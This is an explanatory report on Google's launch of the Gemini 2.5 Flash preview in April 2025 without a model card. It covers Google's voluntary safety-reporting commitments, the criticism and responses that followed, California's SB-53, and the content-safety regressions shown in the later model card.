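# Google's April 2025 launch of Gemini 2.5 Flash without a model card or safety report

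## What did Google release in April 2025, and what was missing?

On 17 April 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the AI models behind its Gemini chatbot and its services for software developers. Google did not publish a model card with it, which is a short document describing a model, how its developer tested it, and its known limits and risks. Google also published no results from tests of the new model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card about two weeks later.

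Google launched 2.5 Flash during a dispute about a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released on 25 March without publishing a model card for three weeks. Much of the public criticism at the time concerned 2.5 Pro and is easy to mistake for criticism of Flash.

### The model

Gemini 2.5 Flash takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text. It is cheaper and faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then Google's most capable model. Google calls both of them "thinking" models because they generate intermediate text that breaks a problem into steps before they answer. This makes answers to mathematical and research questions more accurate, but it takes more time and money.

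Flash gave developers new control over that process. In *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*, Google's announcement for developers, Doshi (2025) explained that they could turn thinking off or set a budget for it. The budget is a limit of 0 to 24,576 tokens (fragments of text about four characters long), and the model doesn't have to use all of it. Among Doshi's sample prompts, translating "thank you" into Spanish needs almost no thinking, while calculating the maximum bending stress in a loaded steel beam needs a good deal. SiliconANGLE reported in *Google launches Gemini 2.5 Flash in preview for developers* (2025) that output cost 60 cents per million tokens with thinking off and $3.50 with it on, almost six times as much.

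Flash was cheap and smaller than 2.5 Pro, but it was close to the best model available that week. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Flash scored 12.1%, SiliconANGLE reported, against 5.1% for the previous Flash model and 18.8% for 2.5 Pro. Doshi said Flash ranked second only to 2.5 Pro on the hard prompts in LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The research group Epoch AI tracks models across many benchmarks, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Apr 2025)* ranks Flash fourth of the 108 models tracked at the time of its release.

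### Documents and release stages

Google's own researchers came up with the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) argued that people who want to use a trained model have no way of understanding its effects before they deploy it. It proposed a standard document that would let them compare models on ethics and fairness as well as the usual measures of performance. *Model Cards*, a later Google page about the practice, compares the information to nutrition labels and drug interaction warnings. It describes today's cards as technical documents written mainly for developers, with some use for companies, regulators and ordinary users. If a card is meant to help people choose a model, it is most useful when the model first becomes available.

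A technical report is a longer paper on a whole family of models. Google publishes one per family, after the family becomes generally available. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which eventually covered these models, compares Flash and Pro with four older Gemini models. Journalists use the names loosely and may call a model card a "safety report", "system card" or "technical report". When a company spokesperson promises "a report", it may therefore not be clear which document they mean.

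Google lets people outside the company use a model at three stages: experimental, preview and general availability. Its developer documentation, *Gemini models*, describes experimental models as releases meant to gather feedback and get Google's latest work to developers quickly. Google may replace an experimental model without notice and does not guarantee that it will become a stable product. A preview model may also be unsuitable for production use, that is, for finished products that customers rely on. It has tighter usage limits, though Google may charge for it. At general availability, Google supports the model for production use and usually stops changing it.

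Google does not distinguish sharply between experimental and preview models. It lists the April preview of Flash in a table headed "Previous experimental models". The label mattered in this dispute because Google cited 2.5 Pro's experimental status as its reason for releasing that model without a model card. None of the labels indicates how many people can use a model.

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for testing its most capable models for abilities that could cause severe harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Google (2025) explained in a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that the framework is based on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

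A frontier safety evaluation checks a model against those levels, while a content safety evaluation measures how often a model's answers break Google's rules on harmful material such as hate speech or sexually explicit text. A model can do well on content safety and still have the technical knowledge that a frontier safety evaluation tests for.

### From 25 March to 17 April

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer called it the company's most intelligent model and reported leading scores in mathematics, science and coding (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Developers could use it in Google AI Studio, the company's tool for trying out models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The post did not mention safety testing, and Google released the model without a model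 card.

Criticism began within days. The weekly newsletter Transformer called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had done any safety evaluations, and pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all published such documents.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that 2.5 Pro had gone through testing before its release, and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April that there was still no model card for 2.5 Pro. They also reported that Google had not answered their questions about whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI models.

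That same day, at a conference in Las Vegas, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not yet release it. Pichai (2025), in *Google Cloud Next 25*, said Flash was "coming soon" to AI Studio, the cloud platform Vertex AI and the Gemini app, and that Google would soon share more details about the model and its performance. TechCrunch, a technology news site, noted in its report on the announcement that Google had published no safety or technical report on Flash.

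Some accounts treat this announcement and the release eight days later as a single event. The distinction affects how serious the missing report was, because on 9 April the public could not yet use the product and Google could still have published one in time for the launch.

On 16 April, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days after releasing the model. On 17 April, it opened the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still had no model card. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that a report on Flash was "coming soon".

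Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash to the public as well as to developers, although the word "preview" suggests a limited trial. Google's *Developers can now start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) states that the model is "also available to everyone in the Gemini app". According to Doshi's post, users could pick it from a dropdown menu. SiliconANGLE's story on the launch described only a release to developers.

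Five days later, in its report to the OECD, Google called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation" and described the usual order as internal tests, then trusted external testers, then a small portion of users. Flash may well have gone through such trials before 17 April, but by that date it had been released well beyond a small portion of users.

### What the public could read on 17 April

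The public could read nothing about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's two launch posts covered speed, price and reasoning, but neither mentioned safety tests or a model card.

The nearest substitute was Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published a day earlier for the larger model. It has seven numbered pages, though *Fortune* counted six, possibly because the last contains little more than a short list of safeguards. One full page is a table comparing the model with five competing models on twelve capability benchmarks. The safety results are in a much smaller table of five rows.

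All five are differences from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table below shows them alongside the same measures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the direct predecessor of 2.5 Flash, from Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated 15 April. The figures are changes in percentage points. In the first three rows, a minus sign means fewer violations of Google's content rules, and in the last two, a plus sign means an improvement.

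| Automated test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Prompts in several languages | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Text answers to images | −4.2 | +1.5 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +1.5 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6 | no change |

The figures for 2.5 Pro all show improvement, but they are hard to interpret because Google gave the size of each change without the starting rate. A reader cannot tell whether violations in text fell from 5% to about 1% or from 30% to about 26%. The figures come only from automated tests. Google wrote that specialist teams had also tried by hand to provoke bad behaviour (known as red teaming), and that evaluators outside the development team had run separate checks to inform the decision to release. It gave no results for the red teaming and summarised the separate checks only in words,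 reporting "low violation rates" and an improvement over Gemini 1.5. The main safety limitations it named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

The card had no results on dangerous capabilities. On page 5, the card dated 16 April lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the kinds of evaluation Google did on 2.5 Pro, and links to the framework. Some press accounts wrongly reported that the card did not mention the framework at all.

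The complaint behind the error still holds, because the card has only that one line on the subject. Readers could learn that Google had tested 2.5 Pro under the framework, but not which abilities it tested, what the scores were, or how close the model came to a critical capability level. Google later added those results, and its updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, has a full section on them.

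In the April card, Google wrote that it would publish separate reports on dangerous capability evaluations at regular intervals, "including one coming soon", but did not specify which model that one would cover. This was a separate commitment from the spokesperson's "coming soon" about Flash. The full technical report would take longer because it had to wait until the 2.5 series was generally available.

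Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the 2.5 Pro card "meager". He saw two possible explanations for the missing results (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might have released 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Alternatively, it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users.

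The card gives some support to the second explanation. In it, Google said that a range of evaluations had taken place before release, and included the framework evaluations in the list that followed. But Google did not date the individual tests, so outsiders could not rule out the first explanation. Google told *Fortune* that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google did not publish even a list of tests for 2.5 Flash. The card for its predecessor, 2.0 Flash, was no substitute, because the new model had reasoning abilities that the old one lacked. That card also mentioned framework evaluations but gave no results. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives 5 February 2025 as the release date for the stable version of 2.0 Flash, and the card is dated nearly ten weeks later.

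## Did the missing documents break Google's promises?

Google probably did not break the wording of any promise by launching Gemini 2.5 Flash without a model card. It had made three voluntary promises to publish safety information about its models, but none set a deadline. The launch did go against their purpose, since people were using Flash for about two weeks before Google published anything about its risks. Critics had a stronger case over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that model clearly fell within the promises and Google took months to say who outside the company had tested it.

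Google made the first promise in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). According to Nolan and Kahn, Google also agreed to follow the G7's October 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The third promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other organisations accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

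| | White House | G7 code | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the "current industry frontier" | The most advanced AI systems | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| What to publish | A report on each significant new model, with safety evaluations, limitations and societal risks | A "transparency report" on each significant release, with similar contents | Capabilities and limitations, how the company manages severe risks, and the role of outsiders |
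| Deadline | None | None | None, except for a general safety framework due by the next summit |
| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to disclose | Companies act in proportion to the risk | Information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets that outweigh the public benefit |

The term "model card" does not appear in any of the three texts. A model card would fulfil the promises, and so would a report under another name.

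### The White House commitments

Whether this promise covered Flash depends on what "current" means. The commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and their examples of that frontier are 2023 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

If "current" means July 2023, the promise covered Flash, which was among the strongest models of April 2025 and almost certainly more capable than GPT-4 had been two years earlier. If "current" means the day of each release, the promise did not cover Flash, because Google's better model, 2.5 Pro, was already available. 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered on either reading, as Nolan and Kahn concluded.

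The moving frontier seems the more natural reading. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The companies also meant them to last until regulation replaced them. If the frontier were fixed at 2023, the commitments would soon have applied to many cheap, ordinary models. But a moving frontier also has an odd result, because a company owes no report on a model that comes second, however capable it is.

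Even if the promise did cover Flash, Google had not agreed to publish by launch day. Commitment 6 calls for reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope" but gives no date. Under the introduction to the commitments, companies must check a product's safety before releasing it, and that duty includes publishing the results of their assessments. Someone could fairly argue that publication should therefore also come before release, but the introduction sets out principles, and Commitment 6 does not include that timing.

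The stated purpose of commitment 6 is for users to understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A report published two weeks late leaves the first users without that understanding, so the launch seems to conflict more with the commitment's purpose than with its wording.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 code applies more easily to Flash, because it is not limited to models that beat their competitors. It is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", which should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". Flash's release to every user of the Gemini app seems significant.

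The reports should include details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming to test whether the model was fit to leave development. They should also be clear enough for developers and users to interpret the model's output and use it appropriately. A developer who started building a product with Flash on 17 April had no such report.

The code is weak in other ways. The G7 governments describe it as "voluntary guidance", most of its provisions use "should", and companies are to follow them in a way that is "commensurate to the risks". A company could say that a smaller model needs only a shorter report, or a later one. With Flash, Google was slow to do what the code recommends, but the code sets no deadline, so it is difficult to call this a breach.

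### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This test is easier to meet than the White House one because a model only has to match the most advanced models. The UK government used almost the same definition for its 2023 summit, but referred to "today's most advanced models". The Seoul version omits "today's", which suggests that the standard rises as models improve.

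Flash is a borderline case of "the most advanced models." It scored well below 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, so it did not match the best model available. But it came close behind on other measures, and the phrase is plural. If the phrase means a group of leading models, Flash was one of them.

That same month, OpenAI took the narrower view of its own GPT-4.1 and declined to publish a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks below OpenAI's threshold for withholding a model, and that without a new report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. The missing report on Flash left a similar gap, since Flash had reasoning abilities that its predecessor lacked.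 Google did not use OpenAI's argument, however, and told journalists that a report on Flash was coming.

If the commitments did cover Flash, three of their eight numbered paragraphs matter most.

Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which the company can do without publishing anything. There is no evidence that Google skipped this assessment for Flash, but on 17 April there was no public evidence that it had done one. Google later relied at least partly on tests of 2.5 Pro, which the paragraph does not clearly rule out. Companies should also consider outside evaluations, but only "as appropriate".

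Paragraph VII calls for "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs, which cover risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards. This could mean publishing the results for each model or a general account of how the company works. When the UK government announced the agreement in 2024, it said companies had committed to public transparency "on their approaches to frontier AI safety", which favours the general account. Google had already published one in its Frontier Safety Framework.

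The two exceptions to paragraph VII probably don't help Google much. A company might reasonably withhold its test questions about weapons, or commercially sensitive details of how a model works. But simply stating that a model had passed its tests seems unlikely to increase risk or reveal a secret. Even where an exception applies, the company should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, as appropriate. For Google, that is the US government, because the company has its headquarters in the United States.

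Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company may involve no outsiders provided it says so. Google gave no such explanation for Flash at launch. The paragraph again sets no deadline, and a general description might satisfy it. In a report to the OECD five days after the launch, Google said that its releases usually include a stage involving trusted external testers.

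The best argument for a duty to publish at launch comes from the preamble, where the companies promise to follow "current best practices", including publicly reporting what their models can do and where they fall short. If best practice in 2025 was to publish a model card at launch, Google did not follow it. But practice was uneven, and Google's main rivals sometimes published such documents late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later.

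### The critics and Google's replies

Most of the public criticism was about 2.5 Pro, and some of it came before Flash was available. On 9 April, Kevin Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that it was "particularly disappointing" to see companies' safety reports lag behind their releases after the companies had volunteered to produce them. If they could not meet even their most basic commitments, he said, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly". He wanted lawmakers to impose transparency requirements that companies could not shirk. He later called the 2.5 Pro card "meager".

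Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI with cars and planes, which manufacturers can't rush to market and check for safety later. She thought safety standards were falling across the industry and blamed growing pressure on companies to be first. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank IAPS, criticised Google's report on 2.5 Pro after it appeared. IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* presents his comments as part of growing concern about how AI companies disclose risks.

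Google replied that it had tested 2.5 Pro before releasing it. If so, Wachter's comparison is a little unfair, because Google checked its product first and published the results later. Her demand for transparency still applies, because a statement that tests took place partly addresses paragraph I of the Seoul commitments but leaves out what the tests found and who ran them.

Google also called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It can defend that answer on the missing model card by pointing to the wording of all three promises. But the answer largely fails to address Bankston's complaint that safety reports were not keeping pace with releases. The promises set no deadline, so they are of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a new model.

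Google's third reply was that 2.5 Pro was only an experimental release. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, gave this explanation on 3 April, according to TIME. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a model card. Google may have followed the same rule before. In a footnote to its list of model cards, it says it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

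The explanation was already weak for 2.5 Pro. Days before Doshi gave it, Google had opened that model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

Flash's preview status does not explain why it launched without a model card. Google called Flash a preview, but it offered the model to everyone in the Gemini app and charged developers to use it. The White House promise refers to "public releases" and the G7 code to "significant releases". Neither exempts experiments or previews, and the Seoul text does not define deployment at all. Google also published cards for both models before general availability. It published the card for 2.5 Pro while that model was still in preview, and the one for Flash about two weeks after launch. Google (2025) did not change the status on Flash's card to general availability until the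 version of 26 June.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. The activist group PauseAI UK organised the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which is addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. It now has 63 signatories, including members of both houses of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

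The letter is about Gemini 2.5 Pro and does not mention Flash, but one of its arguments applies to both models. The signatories rejected the "experimental" label and argued that Google has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and name the government agencies and other outside testers for each release, with the dates of their tests.

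The signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII, the duty to explain the role of outsiders, which is a better basis than the missing model card. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of explicitly breaking paragraph VIII, and of breaking the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing late and leaving external testing out of its first report.

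Journalists had asked Google whether government institutes had tested 2.5 Pro, and Google had not answered. On 28 April it added "third party external testers" to the model card without naming them. PauseAI found that none of the reports Google published up to June named them or stated whether governments had taken part. Paragraph VIII does not oblige a company to answer reporters, and it sets no deadline. But after several months, Google still had not explained the role of governments in testing its most capable model, which is hard to reconcile with the paragraph's wording.

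In reply to the letter, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson told TIME, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers of 2.5 Pro.

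Google told TIME, however, that it gave the institute access to 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March. The institute may still have found something useful, but it could not have influenced the decision to release. This does not clearly break paragraph I, which leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement, and the British government is not Google's home government. But it makes the spokesperson's answer less reassuring. That answer also referred only to "Gemini 2.5", and the details Google gave TIME concerned 2.5 Pro, so neither establishes that the institute tested Flash.

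The common objection that other companies did worse is no defence to the charge that Google broke its own promise, though it is a fair reason not to treat Google as uniquely careless. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it when the letter appeared. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for 2.5 Pro. OpenAI never intended to publish a card for GPT-4.1. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about these cases too and had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London. He took the comparison as evidence that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

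### Would the launch be legal now?

A launch like this one could now be unlawful in California, depending on how much computing power Google used to train the model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to Flash's launch in April 2025, but its definitions are precise enough to compare with the facts of the launch.

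The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Performance is not part of the definition, so Flash's place near the top of the rankings would not bring it within the law. A smaller model may fall below the threshold even when a larger model in the same family is above it. Companies can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the definition does not make clear whether the computing used for the large model would then count.

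If Flash was above the threshold, the next question is whether the preview counted as deployment. The law defines deployment as letting outsiders use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. It makes an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Google could argue that it released the preview to gather feedback, but that argument would be weak. Every user of the app could choose the model and developers were paying for it, and their main purpose was to use it.

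California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. A model card qualifies if it contains the required information, but publishing one two weeks after deployment, or promising that one was "coming soon", would not meet the deadline. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, like Google, the report must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In effect, the law makes the main requests of the Seoul commitments mandatory and sets a deadline for meeting them.

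The company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit. Failing to publish carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

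If Flash was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Google could repeat the launch in California today without breaking this requirement. The legislature noted in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027.

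## When did the documents appear, and what did they show?

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash between 28 April and 4 May 2025, 11 to 17 days after it released the preview. In the card, Google reported that the model broke its content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automated tests. The version released for general use in June did even worse. Google attributed this mostly to false alarms and to mild violations that users had explicitly asked for, but it published too little for outsiders to check this explanation.

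All of these results come from content safety evaluations, not from tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The dates

Google has revised the card since first publishing it. The 26 June version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), mentions "previous iterations" in a footnote but gives only its own date, so press coverage is the best evidence for when the first version appeared.

TechCrunch reported on that first version, and other sites repeated the story. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, Google released the document "this week" and had published a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on Monday. Google added to the 2.5 Pro card on Monday 28 April, so the Flash card probably came out that week. The blog post *Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Model Shows Safety Regression in Google’s Internal Tests* (2025), which repeats the news, is from the following Monday, 5 May.

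Shapiro (2025) wrote in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* that Monday's report also covered Flash. If so, the delay was 11 days. But Shapiro may have merged two documents, since the other account describes Monday's report as covering only 2.5 Pro.

Google made 2.5 Flash generally available on 17 June. The technical report on the 2.5 family, which had to wait until then, was out by 26 June, when Google linked to it in the updated Flash card. The report therefore appeared 61 to 70 days after the Flash preview.

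The card of 26 June has results for two versions of 2.5 Flash, the April preview and the generally available model. The second set is probably from a model that people could use before June. Google's notes on the capability tests list only two versions of 2.5 Flash, and the later one's identifier ends in "05-20", which suggests a preview from 20 May. Google says in a footnote that it changed the names in the card once the model was generally available. "The June version" below means this later model.

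The June version scored 82.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 78.3% for the April preview, and was much better at editing code. But its score on a mathematics competition fell from 78% to 72%, and it did slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam and on a test of factual knowledge.

### The content safety results

The table shows each version's change from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points. In the first three rows, a plus sign means more violations of Google's content rules, and in the last two it means an improvement.

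| Automated test | April preview | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Prompts in several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Text answers to images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The rules cover six kinds of content: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous instructions or encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google did not break the results down by category, so readers can't tell from this table whether a rise came from risqué fiction or from instructions for self-harm.

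As with 2.5 Pro, Google left out the starting rates. The 4.1-point increase on text prompts could mean that violations rose from 1% of answers to 5.1%, about five times as many, or from 20% to 24.1%, about a fifth more. Google's card describes the changes as absolute, but the "4.1% regression" in press reports could be mistaken for a relative change, say from 20% to 20.8%.

A violation rate cannot be below zero, so the table's figures mean that the automated grader marked at least 8.7% of the June version's answers to text prompts and 12.9% of its answers to image prompts as violations. These rates may not reflect ordinary conversations, because developers often fill such tests with prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, and Google did not describe its prompts or say how many it used.

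The card for 2.0 Flash contains one hint about the starting rate. Google wrote there that the model had done slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on images, "though the overall violation rates remained low". If low meant 3%, for example, an increase of 9.6 points would more than quadruple the rate. But that remark was about a separate set of tests, and Google did not say what it counted as low.

The size of the changes also depends heavily on how Google runs the tests. Google warned in the Flash card that it had improved its evaluations and that the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. In its 9 May update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google gave results from revised tests for the same March version that the April card covered. The measured improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 points to 7.0 on text prompts and fell from 4.2 points to 0.8 on images.

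So changing the test moved the results by more than three points in each case, nearly as much as the whole increase on text prompts for the Flash preview. This is a reason to ignore the small changes in the multilingual row, but a weaker reason to doubt the other results, because Google compared both versions of 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash and found more violations on text and images each time.

The figures also can't show whether 2.5 Flash was less safe than 2.5 Pro. Google compared 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gave no actual rate for any of the four models.

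### Google's explanation

A Google spokesperson confirmed that Flash "performs worse on text-to-text and image-to-text safety", Shapiro reported. To explain the result, Google said in the June card that it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and give fewer unhelpful responses, and that the models were more willing to answer prompts that older models had wrongly refused.

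In the model card for the previous model, 2.0 Flash, Google named over-refusal as one of the main safety limitations. The model would sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions such as "Do I sound Italian?" Google no longer listed over-refusal as a limitation of 2.5 Flash, which is consistent with the newer model's large gain in following instructions while remaining safe.

A model that refuses fewer requests will probably break more rules too, since a refusal doesn't contain hateful or sexual content. Google's staff reviewed the answers that the automated tests had flagged and found that they were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The flagged answers were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction.

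This is plausible, but it combines two different findings. A false positive is an answer that broke no rule, while a non-egregious violation did break one. The new model was hardly less safe than the old one if nearly all the additional flags were false positives, but it had become less safe in a limited way if nearly all were mild violations. Google did not give the proportions.

False positives would also explain an increase only if the grader made more of them with the new model than with the old one. It may well have, because a grader has little to flag in a refusal but might easily misclassify a racist character's speech in a novel as the model's own hate speech.

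Google's other evidence came from assurance evaluations, which are run by people outside the development team. These evaluators keep their prompts from the developers, so the developers cannot train the model to pass those tests. Google reported that 2.5 Flash performed similarly to 2.0 Flash on its content rules, including those on child safety.

One reason to give these tests more weight than the automated ones is that the evaluators were more independent and the prompts were secret. But Google gave no figures for them and did not explain why they showed no clear decline when the automated tests showed one. The assurance tests may have used more serious prompts, or people may have checked the answers and removed false positives. "Similar" could also include a small decline.

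The first version of the card already contained part of this explanation. All Global News reported that Google partly blamed false positives and admitted that Flash sometimes produced rule-breaking content when users explicitly asked for it. Google had also described the violations as not severe. Neither news account mentions historical fiction or the assurance results, so Google may have added those later.

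In the first card, Google acknowledged that there was naturally a "tension" between following instructions on sensitive topics and breaking its safety rules, and that its results reflected this. Google also removed that sentence from the June card, writing instead about answering accurately while "prioritizing safety". By then, the increase in the violation rate on text prompts over 2.0 Flash was more than twice as large as it had been for the April preview. Even so, the only main safety limitation Google named was the model's tone, which could be "preachy".

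### Could outsiders check it?

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, accepted that there was a trade-off, because some users ask for things that break the rules. But he objected that Google had given little detail about the cases in which Flash broke them. Without that detail, he told TechCrunch, "it's hard for independent analysts to know whether there's a problem".

TechCrunch tested Flash and found that it readily wrote essays in favour of replacing human judges with AI, weakening due process in American courts, and widespread warrantless government surveillance. On SpeechMap, a benchmark that tracks how models respond to controversial requests, Flash refused far less often than its predecessor.

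These tests support Google's claim that the new model refused less. They do not show whether the violations were serious, because a one-sided essay about surveillance does not obviously fall under any of Google's six categories, and many people would want a model to write one.

Woodside's objection seems right. Google could have answered much of it without publishing any harmful text, by giving the starting rates, the share of flagged answers that were false positives, and the number of violations in each category. Google's explanation may be accurate, but readers could not check it.

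### How long did other models wait?

Of the three Gemini models for which Google published cards that April, Flash had the shortest gap between launch and card. In the table, "by" means that the card existed no later than the date given, but its exact date of first publication is unclear.

| Model | Release | First model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 (general availability) | 15 April 2025 | 69 days |
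| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 (preview) | 28 April to 4 May 2025 | 11 to 17 days |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | By 21 July 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 (public release) | By 13 October 2026 | None |

The comparison favors 2.0 Flash, because its delay is counted from general availability and the next two are counted from an earlier stage. Google published the 2.5 Flash card more than six weeks before that model became generally available. 2.0 Flash was already a finished product when it lacked a card, so the preview label cannot explain all of Google's delays.

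Google published the first cards for all three 2025 models within three weeks of one another, though it had released the models over more than two months. This suggests that the delays depended less on testing time than on when Google wrote the cards. It had been slow with other safety documents as well. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reports that Woodside criticised the 2.5 Pro report and pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

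By 2026, Google was publishing at least some model cards on time. *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here* (Sankrityayan, 2026) dates that model's launch to 21 July. Google's index of model cards lists the card's latest update as the same day, so the card must have existed by then. The index is less useful for finding when older models' cards first appeared. For 2.5 Flash, it lists 26 September 2025, five months after the launch, because Google had revised the card again.

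Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. It gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). That same day it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The index also lists 13 October as the model card's date.

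Google also published a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October with no day given. It has more than 90 pages, with sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and testing by outsiders. Argon's first users may have had the model for up to 13 days before these documents came out, but they were a small group of specialists, unlike the first users of the Flash preview.

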